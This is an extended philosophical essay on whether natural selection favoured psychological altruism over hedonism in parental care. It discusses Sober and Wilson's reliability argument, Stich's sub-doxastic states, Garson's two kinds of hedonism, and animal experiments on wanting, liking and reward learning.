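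Backups almost always use resources, and selection favours one only if the added reliability is worth them. On this point the comparison with the heart seems unfair to Sober and Wilson. A second heart would need a great deal of tissue and energy, but a hedonistic parent already has most of the parts for a second desire, so adding one might take very little.

But the altruistic desire needs little extra machinery as a backup because it shares so many parts with the hedonistic motive. It can't help when one of those shared parts fails, only when the failure is in the hedonistic motive itself.

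Suppose a parent notices a child's need 95% of the time, distress follows 98% of the time, and a final step shared by the hedonistic and altruistic routes works 90% of the time. The hedonist helps with probability 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90, or about 83.8%. A perfect altruistic backup for the missing distress would raise this to 85.5%, so about 17 more children would be helped in every thousand emergencies. That could matter a great deal to selection if the backup had almost no drawbacks. In this example, though, the whole benefit comes from cases in which distress fails to appear. Someone who has already counted missing distress as evidence for altruism shouldn't count redundancy as separate evidence of the same strength.

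Backups have another drawback, which Stich doesn't discuss. A parent who acts on either of two signals, like a bacterium with two detectors, has more false alarms. If each signal gives a false alarm on 5% of the occasions when the child doesn't need help, and the two are independent, the parent responds needlessly on 9.75% of those occasions (1 − 0.95²).

Whether this matters depends on how often children really need help and how much each mistake costs. Suppose that each signal also misses 10% of real needs, so that two independent signals together miss only 1%. The following figures show what the second signal adds over 1,000 occasions:

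| How often the child needs help | Extra needs met | Extra false alarms | Second signal pays if a missed need costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 occasion in 10 | 9 | about 43 | about 5 false alarms |
| 1 occasion in 1,000 | 0.09 | about 47 | about 530 false alarms |

A child's death certainly harms a parent's reproductive success more than 530 short walks to the pond do, but a missed snack probably doesn't. The argument from redundancy is therefore strongest for serious dangers, and for needs that arise often enough to give a second signal something to detect.

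In Sober and Wilson's model, the false alarms wouldn't be fully independent, because both routes begin with the belief that the child needs help. A parent who wrongly believes that a child has fallen into the pond would act on either desire. Adding an altruistic desire to a hedonist would produce new false alarms mainly when a mistaken belief caused no distress. This overlap means the backup adds fewer false alarms, but it also makes the backup less useful, because routes that produce the same false alarms also tend to fail in the same cases when the child does need help.

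Redundancy can still provide some evidence that parents have both kinds of desire, provided that the altruistic desire required few biological resources and sometimes worked when distress did not. Nobody has established either condition, so redundancy falls well short of a reason to accept altruism outright. Researchers could, however, investigate both conditions by studying brains and behaviour.

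### Why not a desire for fitness itself?

The direct/indirect asymmetry may seem to prove too much. It favours a desire for the child's welfare over a desire for pleasure, but a child's welfare is itself only a means to grandchildren and later descendants. If selection always favoured the more direct desire, it should have given us an ultimate desire to maximise our own inclusive fitness. It plainly didn't, since people use contraception and few men try to donate as much sperm as possible.

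The natural reply is that such a desire wasn't available. People can't want something they have no way of thinking about, and nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness until Hamilton introduced it in 1964. But our ancestors could think about having grandchildren, so this reply doesn't cover every desire of the kind. To exclude the desire for grandchildren, it also needs the condition that the organism detect the direct target at least as well as the indirect one.

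A mother can tell that her baby is hungry much more easily than she can tell whether feeding the baby now, rather than gathering food for an older child, will leave her with more descendants in fifty years. Suppose she judges hunger correctly 95% of the time but the effect on her descendants only 60% of the time, and that relieving hunger is the right thing for her fitness 90% of the time. By the same calculation as for the bacterium, acting on her judgment of hunger leads to the right action 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10), compared with 60% for acting on her guesses about descendants. Economists and biologists have since built formal models of why selection would give organisms more immediate goals than fitness.

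A hedonist might also use this reply, arguing that parents perhaps detect their own feelings better than they detect a child's welfare, so selection should have produced only desires about those feelings. That doesn't work for the child on the ice, because the parent's distress comes from the belief that the child is in danger. If the belief is wrong, the distress is misplaced too, however clearly the parent feels it. The argument is more plausible for the crying baby, because the parent hears the noise before forming a belief about the baby's welfare.

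The reply creates a problem for Sober and Wilson. If selection can favor a desire because its object is easy for parents to detect, the child's welfare is only one of several possible objects. A parent might want, for its own sake, that the baby stop crying or that the child stay within sight. These desires would produce a good deal of care, and they aren't desires for pleasure. But they aren't clearly desires for the child's good either, so a parent who had only these would be a counterexample to hedonism without clearly being an altruist.

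### Were there altruists for selection to favour?

Schulz's distinction between what is adaptive and what evolved makes it more important whether altruistic desires were available for selection to act on. Sober and Wilson argue that an altruist needs no psychological mechanisms that a hedonist lacks. Even if they are right, that doesn't show that a mutation ever produced altruistic desires, or could have done so without disturbing other desires.

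However, hedonism may not have come first. A rat that retrieves its pups may have feelings, but it needn't have beliefs about what will make it feel better. A hedonist, in the sense used in this debate, does have such beliefs, and one who acts on present distress must also know what caused it. An ancestor that could recognise a hungry infant but couldn't think about its own feelings could therefore have been a simple kind of altruist, but not this kind of hedonist. Availability might then favour altruism, though this is a guess, because fossils don't preserve beliefs or desires.

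The question of energy is no easier to settle. Sober and Wilson see no reason to expect a difference between altruism and hedonism, but they have not measured the energy each requires. They also compare the two motives separately, though they think actual parents have both. Such parents need everything the hedonist needs, plus another ultimate desire and some way of settling conflicts between the two. The extra energy this takes may be tiny, but the extra benefit may be tiny too, and the argument works only if the benefit is larger.

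### Can they reject the experiments and keep the argument?

Several critics think that Sober and Wilson can't be so doubtful about psychological experiments and so hopeful about evolution.

When Sober and Wilson discuss experiments, they focus on Batson's. Batson compared his hypothesis about empathy with several egoistic ones, including that people help to end the unpleasant experience of watching someone suffer. If that were their motive, they should help less when they can easily escape the experience without helping. Brunero reports that people who felt strong empathy helped even when they could escape. Sober and Wilson replied that these people might have wanted to avoid feeling guilty afterwards. They accepted that Batson had refuted some simple forms of egoism, but thought that more complicated forms could survive.

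Harman (2000), in *Can evolutionary theory provide evidence against psychological hedonism?*, argues that this strategy undermines Sober and Wilson's own evolutionary argument. To show that a hedonistic explanation will always be available, he says, they need a general procedure for turning any account of motivation into a hedonistic one, not just explanations invented one experiment at a time. But anyone with such a procedure could apply it to the altruistic parent, and so block the argument that selection was unlikely to produce a hedonist.

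Brunero describes a parent who follows a rule he calls EGO-ALT. It gives the same instructions as ALT, which are to do whatever will help the children most, but the parent has this rule only because following it brings warm feelings and prevents guilt. Since the two rules produce the same behaviour, Brunero concludes that they are equally likely to have evolved. If Sober and Wilson objected that the two parents would behave differently, he says, a psychologist could presumably look for the difference in an experiment.

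Brunero himself supplies most of a good answer to EGO-ALT. He contrasts two people who want their fathers to be healthy. Alice wants this because she believes that it will make her mother happy. Barry simply wants it, and having the desire happens to give him a warm feeling, though he has no belief about the connection. Alice's desire is instrumental, while Barry's is not, because he doesn't treat his father's health as a means to anything. If the EGO-ALT parent is like Alice, the desire to help depends on a belief about rewards and has the weaknesses that Sober and Wilson find in hedonism. If the parent is like Barry, the parent is an altruist who also enjoys having the desire to help.

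An egoist might insist that Barry also wants his desire to bring him good feelings. Brunero answers that any desire about one's own desires concerns oneself by definition. An egoist who traces every motive back to such a desire has ruled out altruism by definition, so no experiment or evolutionary argument could bear on the question. Brunero concludes that private rewards such as warm feelings don't threaten altruism in the way Sober and Wilson thought, either in the laboratory or outside it.

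Rosas (2002) makes a related criticism in *Psychological and Evolutionary Evidence for Altruism*. He finds that the reliability argument and Batson's experiments depend on the same everyday assumptions about how beliefs and desires lead people to act. One plausible assumption is that people lose interest in a means once it stops serving their end. Batson relies on this when he expects an egoist to leave if leaving is easier than helping. Sober and Wilson rely on it when they expect a hedonist to give up on a baby who brings no pleasure. Rosas thinks only confusion could lead someone to accept the assumptions in one case and dismiss the evidence in the other.

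*Morality and 'Unto Others'* (2000), Sober and Wilson's reply to their commentators, discusses both the experiments and whether the psychological questions can be answered at all. One defence open to them is that selection can act on differences too small for an experiment to detect. Suppose that one kind of parent leaves 1% more surviving children than another, and that children inherit their parents' kind. If the more successful kind starts as 1% of the population, it will make up 99% after about 920 generations, or roughly 23,000 years. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between helping rates of 85% and 86%, a psychologist would need more than 19,000 parents of each kind, and would have to know in advance which parents were which.

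This answers Harman's dilemma fairly well. A hedonistic explanation can fit every experiment so far even if a hedonistic parent would do worse than an altruistic one over thousands of generations. The argument does less to justify pessimism about future experiments. Besides claiming that the hedonist fails slightly more often, Sober and Wilson say this happens when the distress is missing or too weak, or when helping has stopped bringing relief. Psychologists can look for people in these situations and see whether they still help. If the difference there is large, detecting it wouldn't require tens of thousands of subjects.

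Sesardic also thinks that Sober and Wilson trust the evolutionary argument too much. He calls it original and interesting, but also a "fragile conjecture", and is surprised that they rely on it while being so hard on Batson's research programme, which already has results. Sober told him that some of the egoistic hypotheses Batson had refuted were never very plausible, so refuting them showed little. Sesardic accepts this for some of them, but says that others seemed respectable before Batson tested them and that nobody could have known they would fail.

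## Could a selfish parent be built never to doubt that caring pays?

Sober and Wilson's last argument is about learning. A hedonistic parent helps a child only while believing that helping will relieve or prevent the parent's own pain, and the parent can stop believing this. Stich calls the argument powerful and original, but it doesn't persuade him.

Selfish parents could stop believing that they will feel better if they help their children. A father whose daughter has a chronic illness may do everything he can for her and feel just as wretched afterwards. A mother may read that guilt fades within a month whatever one does. This could persuade her even if it were false, since Stich points out that misleading evidence and irrational theories can also change people's minds. A parent might also find quicker relief, such as a drug. The parent could still believe that helping works, but would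 no longer need to help in order to feel better.

Losing the belief that helping brings relief is much worse for the child than occasionally failing to feel distress. If a parent's distress fails to appear in 2% of emergencies, the parent still responds to the other 98%. But if parents have a 2% chance each year of permanently losing the belief, about 26% of them will have lost it after 15 years, and those parents will have no motive to help at all. These numbers are invented, but they show why Stich takes this weakness more seriously than the others.

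### Two kinds of hedonistic parent

Besides Future Pain Hedonism, in which the parent acts to prevent bad feelings later, Stich describes Current Pain Hedonism, in which the parent acts to end distress already felt. In both, the desire for pleasure combines with a belief about helping to produce an instrumental desire to do whatever is most helpful for the child. From there the hedonist reasons just as an altruist would, for example by working out that a child with a high fever needs a doctor. The two kinds of hedonist hold different beliefs about helping, and different experiences would count against those beliefs:

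| | Future Pain Hedonism | Current Pain Hedonism |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling when the child needs help | None required | Distress, which the parent notices and blames on the child's need |
| Belief about helping | I will feel bad unless I do what is best for my child | Doing what is best for my child will end my distress |
| Experience that counts against the belief | Neglecting the child and feeling fine | Helping the child and still feeling bad |

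A parent who acts on the belief about future pain rarely tests it, because testing it would mean neglecting the child. Similarly, someone who stays off a frozen pond for fear of thin ice never learns whether it would have held. The belief about present distress is easier to disprove, because the parent tests it with every act of help. The father of the chronically ill girl tests it daily and keeps finding it false.

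Stich also corrects a detail in Sober and Wilson's argument, their assumption that a hedonist who helps and feels no better will want to help less next time. Whether a parent reacts this way depends on how the parent explains the disappointment. A parent who has walked up and down all night with a colicky baby may decide that walking was the wrong remedy. The parent can then try something else and go on believing that real help would bring relief. The disappointment is stronger evidence against that belief when the help clearly worked, as when the baby finally falls asleep and the parent feels as bad as before.

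The belief that caring pays may also be true most of the time. If selection made parents feel terrible about neglecting their children, experience would usually confirm that neglect is painful. The problems for hedonism are the cases where neglect isn't painful, and the parents who are talked out of a belief that was serving their children well.

### States that evidence doesn't change

Stich replies on the hedonist's behalf that the crucial belief might be a sub-doxastic state rather than an ordinary belief. Such a state guides behaviour much as a belief does, but it resists evidence and is inaccessible to introspection. Stich introduced the term in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978) for psychological states that help produce our beliefs without being beliefs themselves.

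The rules of grammar are the most familiar example. English speakers say "a big red ball" and find "a red big ball" odd, but few could state the rule they are following. If Noam Chomsky and his followers are right, speakers store such rules and use them to talk and to understand others. Someone who read in a bad textbook that colour words come before size words might believe it but would still say "a big red ball".

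The stored rule has just as little effect on the speaker's beliefs. Suppose a linguist thinks that no rule of English has a certain feature. If she comes to believe that English has a rule with that feature, she will probably see that she was wrong. Yet she may have had that very rule stored in her head since childhood without its leading her to this conclusion. An ordinary belief can combine with almost any other to produce new beliefs, while a stored rule of grammar does little except help the speaker use the language.

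Depth perception works in a similar way. The vision researcher Béla Julesz showed people two patterns of random dots, one to each eye, which matched except that one patch was shifted slightly sideways. People saw the patch in front of the other dots or behind them, but couldn't say why. Their visual systems must have registered the shift, but Stich thinks a person probably couldn't infer their way from any belief into the state that registered it.

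The example closest to the parent's case comes from the psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke. On their account, as Stich reports it, young children reason about objects using innate representations of how objects behave. Many people later learn theories that contradict some of these representations, but the representations persist and still affect how these people perform in experiments.

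Suppose that a mother has an innate sub-doxastic state with the content that she will feel bad unless she does what is best for her child. Together with her desire to avoid pain, this state produces a desire to help. She may once have neglected the child and felt fine, and she may sincerely believe that guilt soon passes, but neither changes the sub-doxastic state, so she still wants to help. Her desire is then as resistant to experience as an altruist's ultimate desire. If so, selection could not have favoured the altruist for being more reliable in this respect.

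Sober and Wilson had said that only an unalterable illusion could keep a hedonistic parent caring for its children when doing so brought disappointment. Stich answers that some illusions increase fitness. Selection seems to have protected useful representations from revision in several areas of the mind, and it often produces the same kind of solution more than once.

This shows that such a parent is possible, but there is little evidence that real parents are like this. The parent's hidden state would have to lead to a desire, whereas the hidden states in the examples of grammar, depth and objects lead to judgments. The closest case in Stich's 1978 paper is a study by E. H. Hess, in which men saw two photographs of a woman and judged her more attractive in the one where her pupils had been enlarged, although they generally couldn't say how the pictures differed. This was still a judgment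 about her looks. Stich argues that sub-doxastic states could also take the place of beliefs when people reason from ends to means, since such reasoning resembles inference. That seems reasonable, but he gives no example.

He also goes too far in concluding that Sober and Wilson's analysis provides no evidence for altruism. Suppose that someone gives altruism a probability of 50%, hedonism with ordinary beliefs 30%, and hedonism with sub-doxastic states 20%. Suppose also that ordinary beliefs are so fragile that reliable care was half as likely to evolve with them as with either alternative. Since reliable care did evolve, the probability of altruism rises to 50/(50 + 15 + 20), or about 59%. It would stay at 50% only for someone who already thought that any hedonistic parent would have sub-doxastic states.

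### What the hidden state leaves unprotected

The drug is still a problem for the parent who helps in order to end present distress. This parent's hidden state represents helping as a way to feel better, but not as the only way. If the parent believed that a pill would work faster, taking it would be the sensible choice. To prevent this, selection would have had to fix a stronger assumption, such as that only helping will end the distress.

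The parent who fears future pain is better protected, because the hidden state represents neglect as painful whatever else the parent does. But this parent might have an ordinary belief that the pill prevents guilt. That belief would conflict with the hidden state, and it isn't clear which would guide the parent's behavior.

The hidden state also does not protect the desire for pleasure, on which a hedonist's desire to help depends. A hedonist who stopped caring how they felt, as might happen in a severe depression, would lose their only reason for wanting to help the child, whereas an altruist who stopped caring about their own feelings could still want the child to be well.

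Selection could in principle have fixed each of these problems by making the hidden state more elaborate or the desire for pleasure more stable, but each fix would make the hedonist behave more like an altruist.

### Is the desire still selfish?

Stich thinks the mother's desire to help would still be instrumental, because it comes from another desire and a representation of how to satisfy it, which is how practical reasoning produces instrumental desires. Schulz (2013), in *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither?*, classifies such cases in the same way. He describes a person with a "sticky" belief that links helping with their own pleasure, and counts that person as an egoist because their only ultimate desire in the case is for that pleasure.

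A good reason to accept this is that the mother would stop wanting to help if the hidden state disappeared, whereas an ultimate desire would remain. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, uses much the same test for ultimate desires, which he says would persist even if the person didn't believe that satisfying them would serve any other desire.

But this definition, like most others, mentions belief. In 1978 Stich argued that sub-doxastic states are not beliefs. He was arguing against Gilbert Harman, who was willing to count even the stimulation of the retina as a belief because we use it as a premise in inference. In *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, Stich (2016) says that both sides would call a desire for another's well-being ultimate if the person doesn't now believe that satisfying it will serve some other desire. Together,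 these two papers seem to make the mother an altruist, because she wants her child to be well and doesn't believe, in Stich's sense of the word, that this will do anything for her.

Stich could reply that he was using "believe" more loosely in his 2016 paper, which doesn't discuss sub-doxastic states. The definition in terms of practical reasoning would still make the parent an egoist. Garson doesn't take a side, but notes that hedonism takes slightly different forms depending on whether rudimentary belief-like states count as beliefs.

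Another example from Stich's 2016 paper shows how small the difference has become. As a teenager, Tom wants to make the Olympic track team, so he wants to go for a long run every day. Later he realises he will never be fast enough, but he still wants to run, even though he doesn't think running is a good means to anything else he wants. Stich says Tom's desire to run has become ultimate.

A desire to help could change in the same way. Imagine two mothers who first wanted to help their children because they believed that neglect would make them feel bad. Both have since lost that belief but kept the desire. In the second mother, a sub-doxastic state with the same content as the lost belief sustains the desire. On Stich's 2006 view, the first mother is now an altruist and the second is still an egoist, although both want their children to be well and would sincerely deny wanting anything in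 return.

They differ only in what would happen if the hidden state vanished, and nothing in ordinary life makes it vanish. Mendonca Junior (2023), in *Altruistic Motivation Beyond Altruistic Desires*, argues that defining altruism by ultimate desires makes the debate virtually impossible to settle, and that philosophers should give up the definition. The second mother supports his argument, but his conclusion seems too strong for hedonists in general. A parent who relied on an ordinary belief that caring pays would stop caring after enough bad nights, which would matter to the child and to anyone studying the parent.

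### Looking for the hidden state

Schulz drew a more hopeful lesson from the exchange in his 2011 defence of Sober and Wilson. If ordinary beliefs are too fragile to sustain parental care, hedonists have to suppose that parents have hidden states that link helping with their own feelings and don't change in response to evidence. Altruists don't have to suppose this, so looking for such states could help researchers settle the dispute even if the evolutionary argument can't do so by itself.

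An obvious experiment is to change what people believe about their own future feelings and see whether they still help. Psychologists have run a similar experiment with strangers instead of parents and children. They started from Batson's finding that people who felt strong empathy helped even when they could easily leave. In one of his experiments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, helping meant taking electric shocks in place of a woman called Elaine.

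Critics suggested that people who felt strong empathy expected Elaine's suffering to keep distressing them if they left. Stocks and his colleagues tested this idea in 2009 by varying how easy people thought it would be to escape the distress psychologically as well as physically. Empathy was still associated with helping when people thought they could escape the distress comparatively easily.

That result counts against the view that people help because of an ordinary belief that they will feel bad otherwise, but not against hedonism with a sub-doxastic state. In the experiment, a hedonist with such a state should keep helping after their ordinary beliefs have changed, just as an altruist would. The Encyclopedia, whose authors include both Stich and Schulz, allows that the belief about escape might not be readily available to introspection.

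Researchers would therefore need signs of the hidden state itself. Linguists infer rules of grammar, which nobody can introspect, from the sentences that speakers accept and reject. A hidden assumption about neglect might be inferred similarly if, for example, parents said on reflection that they wouldn't feel guilty about some harmless lapse, but predicted guilt when given half a second to answer. This would be evidence of a hidden state, but an altruistic parent could have one too. To support hedonism, researchers would also have to show that the desire to help depends on it. The more isolated the state is from the rest of the mind, the better it protects the desire, but the fewer traces it is likely to leave.

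It may be easier to study situations in which the hidden state wouldn't protect the desire to help. If parents help to end their own present distress, a drug that quickly relieved it should make them help less, unless the hidden state also rules out other forms of relief. If parents who took the drug kept helping just as much, that would be evidence against this simpler kind of hedonism.

A hedonist could always answer by describing a more elaborate state. Schulz argues more generally that a desire for one's own pleasure, given a suitably sticky belief, could produce any behaviour that an ultimate desire for others' well-being could, and just as reliably. An egoistic mind could therefore evolve to behave exactly as an altruistic one does. Selection could not then have favoured either one for behaving better. Any remaining evolutionary case has to rest on some other difference between the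 two minds, and Schulz looks for one in the resources each uses.

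## Is pleasure what we want, or what teaches us what to want?

Sober, Wilson and Stich all treat pleasure as something a hedonistic parent aims at. But pleasure could also control what people want without being the thing they want. A toddler who enjoys a first strawberry will probably want another. The toddler wants a strawberry, and the pleasure explains why that desire formed.

Garson uses this difference to separate two kinds of hedonism. Bentham wrote that nature has placed us "under the governance of two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure", and Garson thinks they could govern us in either of two ways.

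Sober and Wilson attack what he calls inferential hedonism, the view that every desire for something other than pleasure depends on a belief that getting it will bring pleasure. People may see the thing as a cause of pleasure or as part of it, as when someone regards health as part of being happy.

According to reinforcement hedonism, an ultimate desire lasts only because it is associated with pleasure, whatever the person believes about the connection. This leaves open what people ultimately want. Garson compares a person's ultimate desires to a population under natural selection. They may be innate or acquired, but only those that pleasure reinforces survive. A desire for a child's welfare can survive this way, so a reinforcement hedonist can accept that parents are psychological altruists.

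### One mother, two explanations

Suppose Nora enjoys looking after her baby son. He smiles when she feeds him and settles when she holds him. Then he falls ill, and for months he cries whatever she does. Caring for him now exhausts her and gives her no pleasure.

If inferential hedonism is true, Nora wants her son to be well because she believes that this will make her feel better. As long as she believes this, she will go on wanting to help him, however miserable the nights are. She will stop wanting to when she loses the belief, which could happen over months or in one evening after reading a persuasive book.

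If reinforcement hedonism is true, Nora may simply want her son to be well. The book doesn't affect this desire, because it doesn't rest on a belief about her own feelings. Each bad night does weaken the desire a little, whether or not she draws any conclusion from it.

A simple learning rule, which is not Garson's, shows how this might happen. Suppose the strength of Nora's desire starts at 1 and each night moves a tenth of the way towards the pleasure she felt, which is 1 on a rewarding night and 0 on a joyless one. After seven joyless nights in a row, the strength is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. After 22, it is below 0.1.

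Garson allows that imagination can also sustain a desire. A monk may want sex all his life and never have it, and on Garson's view the desire lasts because he enjoys thinking about it. If Nora happily pictures her son in good health once a day, and each daydream counts as much as a rewarding night, her desire levels off at around 0.5 instead of falling to zero.

The two theories make different predictions about Nora:

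| What happens | Inferential hedonism | Reinforcement hedonism |
|---|---|---|
| She comes to believe that caring won't make her feel better, although it still does | She stops wanting to help | She still wants to help |
| Caring stops being pleasant, but she still believes that it will pay | She still wants to help | Her desire slowly fades |
| She can take a pill that will make her happy whether or not her son is well | She takes it and has no further reason to help | She may take it, but at least at first she still wants him to be well |

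### Against pleasure as the goal

Garson rejects inferential hedonism mainly because of Sober and Wilson's evolutionary argument, which he considers strong but not decisive. Stich replies to that argument that a hidden, unrevisable state could keep a hedonistic parent caring for its children. Garson thinks the argument survives this reply because such a parent still has more ways to fail than an altruist. For example, a mutation might stop the state from developing. He adds that even a very small difference in reliability can have large effects over a long time.

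This reply is weaker than it looks, because a mutation could also stop the altruist's ultimate desire from developing. The hedonist's extra risk comes from also needing the desire for pleasure, which may hardly ever fail to develop. Suppose that one hedonist in 1,000 lacks the hidden state, one altruist in 1,000 lacks the altruistic desire, and one hedonist in 100,000 lacks the desire for pleasure. Hedonism then produces about one more neglectful parent in every 100,000 than altruism does. Geneticists often put the effective size of the ancestral human population at around 10,000. In a population that small, chance matters more than selection for any advantage much below one in 20,000, such as this one.

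Garson also gives examples that don't depend on evolution. People can badly want revenge while knowing that they probably wouldn't enjoy it. Some Parkinson's patients compulsively want more of their medicine, L-DOPA, although they don't greatly enjoy it and may realise this. Reinforcement hedonism can explain the desire for revenge, since people often enjoy imagining it.

### Dickinson's watermelon and the sick rats

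Garson's evidence for reinforcement hedonism comes mostly from Anthony Dickinson, who studies how animals learn. The lecture notes *Preference vs Aversion* retell a story Dickinson tells about himself. He ate watermelon for the first time, then drank red wine and became ill. The next day he was thirsty and went straight back to the watermelon stall. His appetite faded when he saw the slices, and when he managed to take a bite, he discovered that he couldn't stand them.

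It is odd that he went looking for watermelon if he already had an aversion to it when he woke up, and odd that a harmless bite put him off if he didn't. Dickinson explains this by proposing that two systems guide behaviour. One represents goals and the ways to reach them. The other consists of reflexes, habits and learned associations, and is closely tied to the body's needs. On this account, the illness had changed the second system overnight, but the first still represented watermelon as worth getting.

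In Dickinson's theory, pleasure and pain connect the two systems. An animal that feels sick when it tastes something learns to value it less as a goal, and one that feels good learns to value it more. Without this connection, the goal system could keep directing the animal toward things that harm its body.

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes experiments that Balleine and Dickinson ran on rats in 1991 to test the idea. Thirsty rats spent one session pressing a lever for sugar water. The experimenters then injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, either immediately or after a delay. Only the immediate injection gave the rats an aversion to sugar water. Next, some rats in each group tasted the sugar water again and the others got plain water (*Two Kinds of Motivational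 State*, lecture slides). Finally, the rats went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, so they couldn't learn anything new about sugar water from pressing it.

Only the rats that had fallen ill immediately and then tasted the sugar water again pressed less. Rats that had the aversion but hadn't tasted the sugar water since falling ill kept pressing for it, just as Dickinson still set out for the stall.

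A later experiment suggests that feeling sick was what made rats value a drink less. Thirsty rats worked for both sugar water and salt water, and then fell ill. They tasted one of the drinks again after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, and the other without the drug. Afterwards they worked harder for the drink they had tasted with the drug, whether or not the drug was in their bodies during the final test. So a drink that had lost its value through nausea did not regain it when the rats were protected from nausea.

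Garson concedes that an inferential hedonist could also explain such results by saying that the rat learns that sugar water now feels bad and stops wanting it for that reason. He therefore uses Dickinson's work only as the second step of an argument. If the experiments support one of the two kinds of hedonism, and Sober and Wilson give us good reason to reject the inferential kind, then the experiments support the other.

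But a feeling isn't always necessary. Robert Rescorla found that rats worked less for a food or drink associated with illness even if they hadn't tasted it since. Balleine and colleagues suggest that the distance between the action and the reward matters. They trained 16 rats to perform two actions in order, one with a lever and one with a chain, to get sugar water. Immediate illness made the rats do less of the second action, which came just before the drink, but had no effect on the first. In another experiment, tasting the sugar water again reduced the first action but not the second.

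Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge found a more striking exception, which the essay *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* compares with Dickinson's results. They used rats that had never been short of salt. A small stick popped out of the wall, and then a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rats' mouths. The rats soon tried to avoid the stick. Then the researchers injected them with chemicals that made them feel severely deprived of salt. Almost at once, the rats rushed to the stick and gnawed it, although they had only ever found that salt water unpleasant.

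The essay proposes that innate circuits respond to the body's needs when a reward seems a few seconds away, while an animal has to learn the value of more distant rewards from experience. If human parents are similar, picking up a crying baby might not depend on past pleasure, while working extra shifts to pay for the baby's doctor might. Reinforcement hedonism would then be true of some parental care and false of the rest, though this is a guess that extends research on rats and salt to human parents.

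### Wanting and liking

Berridge distinguishes the pleasure of getting something ("liking") from the pull towards it ("wanting"). In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed earlier research and tested what animals could still do after losing dopamine. They concluded that dopamine may make rewards attractive, but that it doesn't produce the pleasure of a reward or the learning needed to predict it. Liking seems to depend more on the brain's opioids and cannabis-like chemicals.

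Researchers can change wanting and liking separately. *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished paper by the philosopher Peter Carruthers, summarises the results. Stimulating one small region of an animal's brain makes it lick its lips more in response to food, a sign of enjoyment, but doesn't make it eat more. Stimulating another makes it eat more vigorously and work harder for food, but doesn't increase the signs of enjoyment. In some older studies, people with electrodes in similar regions pressed a button almost continually to stimulate themselves, but reported no feelings of pleasure.

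These findings don't refute inferential hedonism, because it is a theory about what people believe. It still fits an addict who no longer enjoys a drug but mistakenly expects to. Garson says that refuting the theory decisively would require a person who wants something while expecting no pleasure from it. Berridge told him that there seemed to be no well-documented case. *Liking versus Wanting* argues that some addicts do reach this state, planning carefully to get a drug while seeing nothing good about taking it. But these addicts may still expect relief from the craving, which a hedonist can count as avoiding pain.

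This research poses a greater threat to reinforcement hedonism. Garson says in a footnote that the theory would be undermined if we discovered that a common cause produces both pleasure and the strengthening of desires, while the pleasure itself does nothing to strengthen them. An experiment he doesn't discuss comes close to showing this.

In *Distinct opioid circuits determine the palatability and the desirability of rewarding events*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2009) trained recently fed rats to press a lever that gave them access to a second lever, which delivered sugar water. Hungry rats like sugar water more, but they don't press the first lever more for it until they have tasted it while hungry. So the researchers kept rats without food for 23 hours, put naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, into one part of the brain, and right afterward let them taste the sugar water.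 They measured liking by how fast the rats licked. The next day, without the drug, they counted how often the rats pressed the first lever when it earned nothing.

| Where the naloxone went | Did hunger make the rats like sugar water more? | Did they work harder for it the next day? |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (control injection) | Yes | Yes |
| Nucleus accumbens shell or ventral pallidum | No | Yes |
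| Basolateral amygdala | Yes | No |

The value of the goal rose without any measurable rise in pleasure, and increases in pleasure did not raise that value. Wassum and colleagues suggest that a third system may send signals about a reward to both places, which would be the kind of common cause Garson's footnote describes.

The experiment doesn't settle the matter. The drug blocked only the increase in liking, so the rats presumably still enjoyed the sugar water about as much as before. Licking speed is an indirect measure of pleasure, and a hungry rat may also feel a relief that its licking doesn't reveal. But the more often reinforcement hedonists appeal to unmeasured pleasure, the more open they are to an objection Schulz raised with Garson, that they might simply be calling whatever strengthens our desires "pleasure". Garson answers this objection by describing how the theory could be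 false. If repeated drug use makes the dopamine system oversensitive, as Berridge thinks, a desire for the drug might persist for reasons unrelated to pleasure.

The failure of reinforcement hedonism would not weaken the case for psychological altruism, because if desires can last without pleasure, so can a desire for a child's welfare.

### Pleasure inside the desire

In *Human Motives* (2024), Carruthers argues that we make decisions by imagining our options and responding to each with some pleasure or displeasure. On this view, pleasure is neither the goal of a desire nor something that preserves it afterwards. A father who hears his daughter coughing at night imagines staying in bed while she coughs, and the thought is unpleasant. He imagines taking her a drink, and the thought is more pleasant, so he gets up. He doesn't need to believe that he will feel better afterwards. The feeling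 he has now becomes part of how he represents the option, which makes the option attractive.

To choose in this way, the father has to compare his daughter's comfort with a warm bed. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015) report in *Pleasure systems in the brain* that very different pleasures activate surprisingly similar circuits in people, which suggests that the brain values them on a common scale and so could compare them.

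Carruthers says this account can support a form of hedonism that avoids all the earlier criticisms. Whether it makes us hedonists depends on what pleasure is. If pleasure is an intrinsically good quality of experience, hedonism follows. Carruthers argues instead that pleasure resembles perception and represents its object as good. When the father takes pleasure in the thought of his daughter sleeping peacefully, he sees her sleeping peacefully as good, much as he might see her blanket as red. Carruthers concludes that people have several kinds of motive, including genuine altruism and a sense of duty.

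In *Pleasure and Desire* (2025), Carruthers says that pleasure represents adaptive value, although the person experiences only a feeling that can be stronger or weaker. He thinks we should explain desire in terms of pleasure, since to desire something is to represent it with pleasure built in. Many philosophers instead explain pleasure in terms of desire, as an experience that one wants to have or to continue. Carruthers objects that people enjoy finishing an unpleasant chore but rarely want to keep doing it or start another.

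The father's pleasure may track his reproductive success without his desire being about it. A taste for sugar tracks energy, but people who want a biscuit seldom want the calories. A harder problem is that Carruthers describes desires as, in effect, representations of future pleasant events. The father is an altruist if "pleasant" means that he sees his daughter's sleep as good, but he may still be a hedonist if it means that her sleep will please him. The studies of decision-making fit either reading, so the case for altruism depends on Carruthers's theory of what pleasure is, and a philosopher who rejects that theory can accept the science and remain a hedonist.

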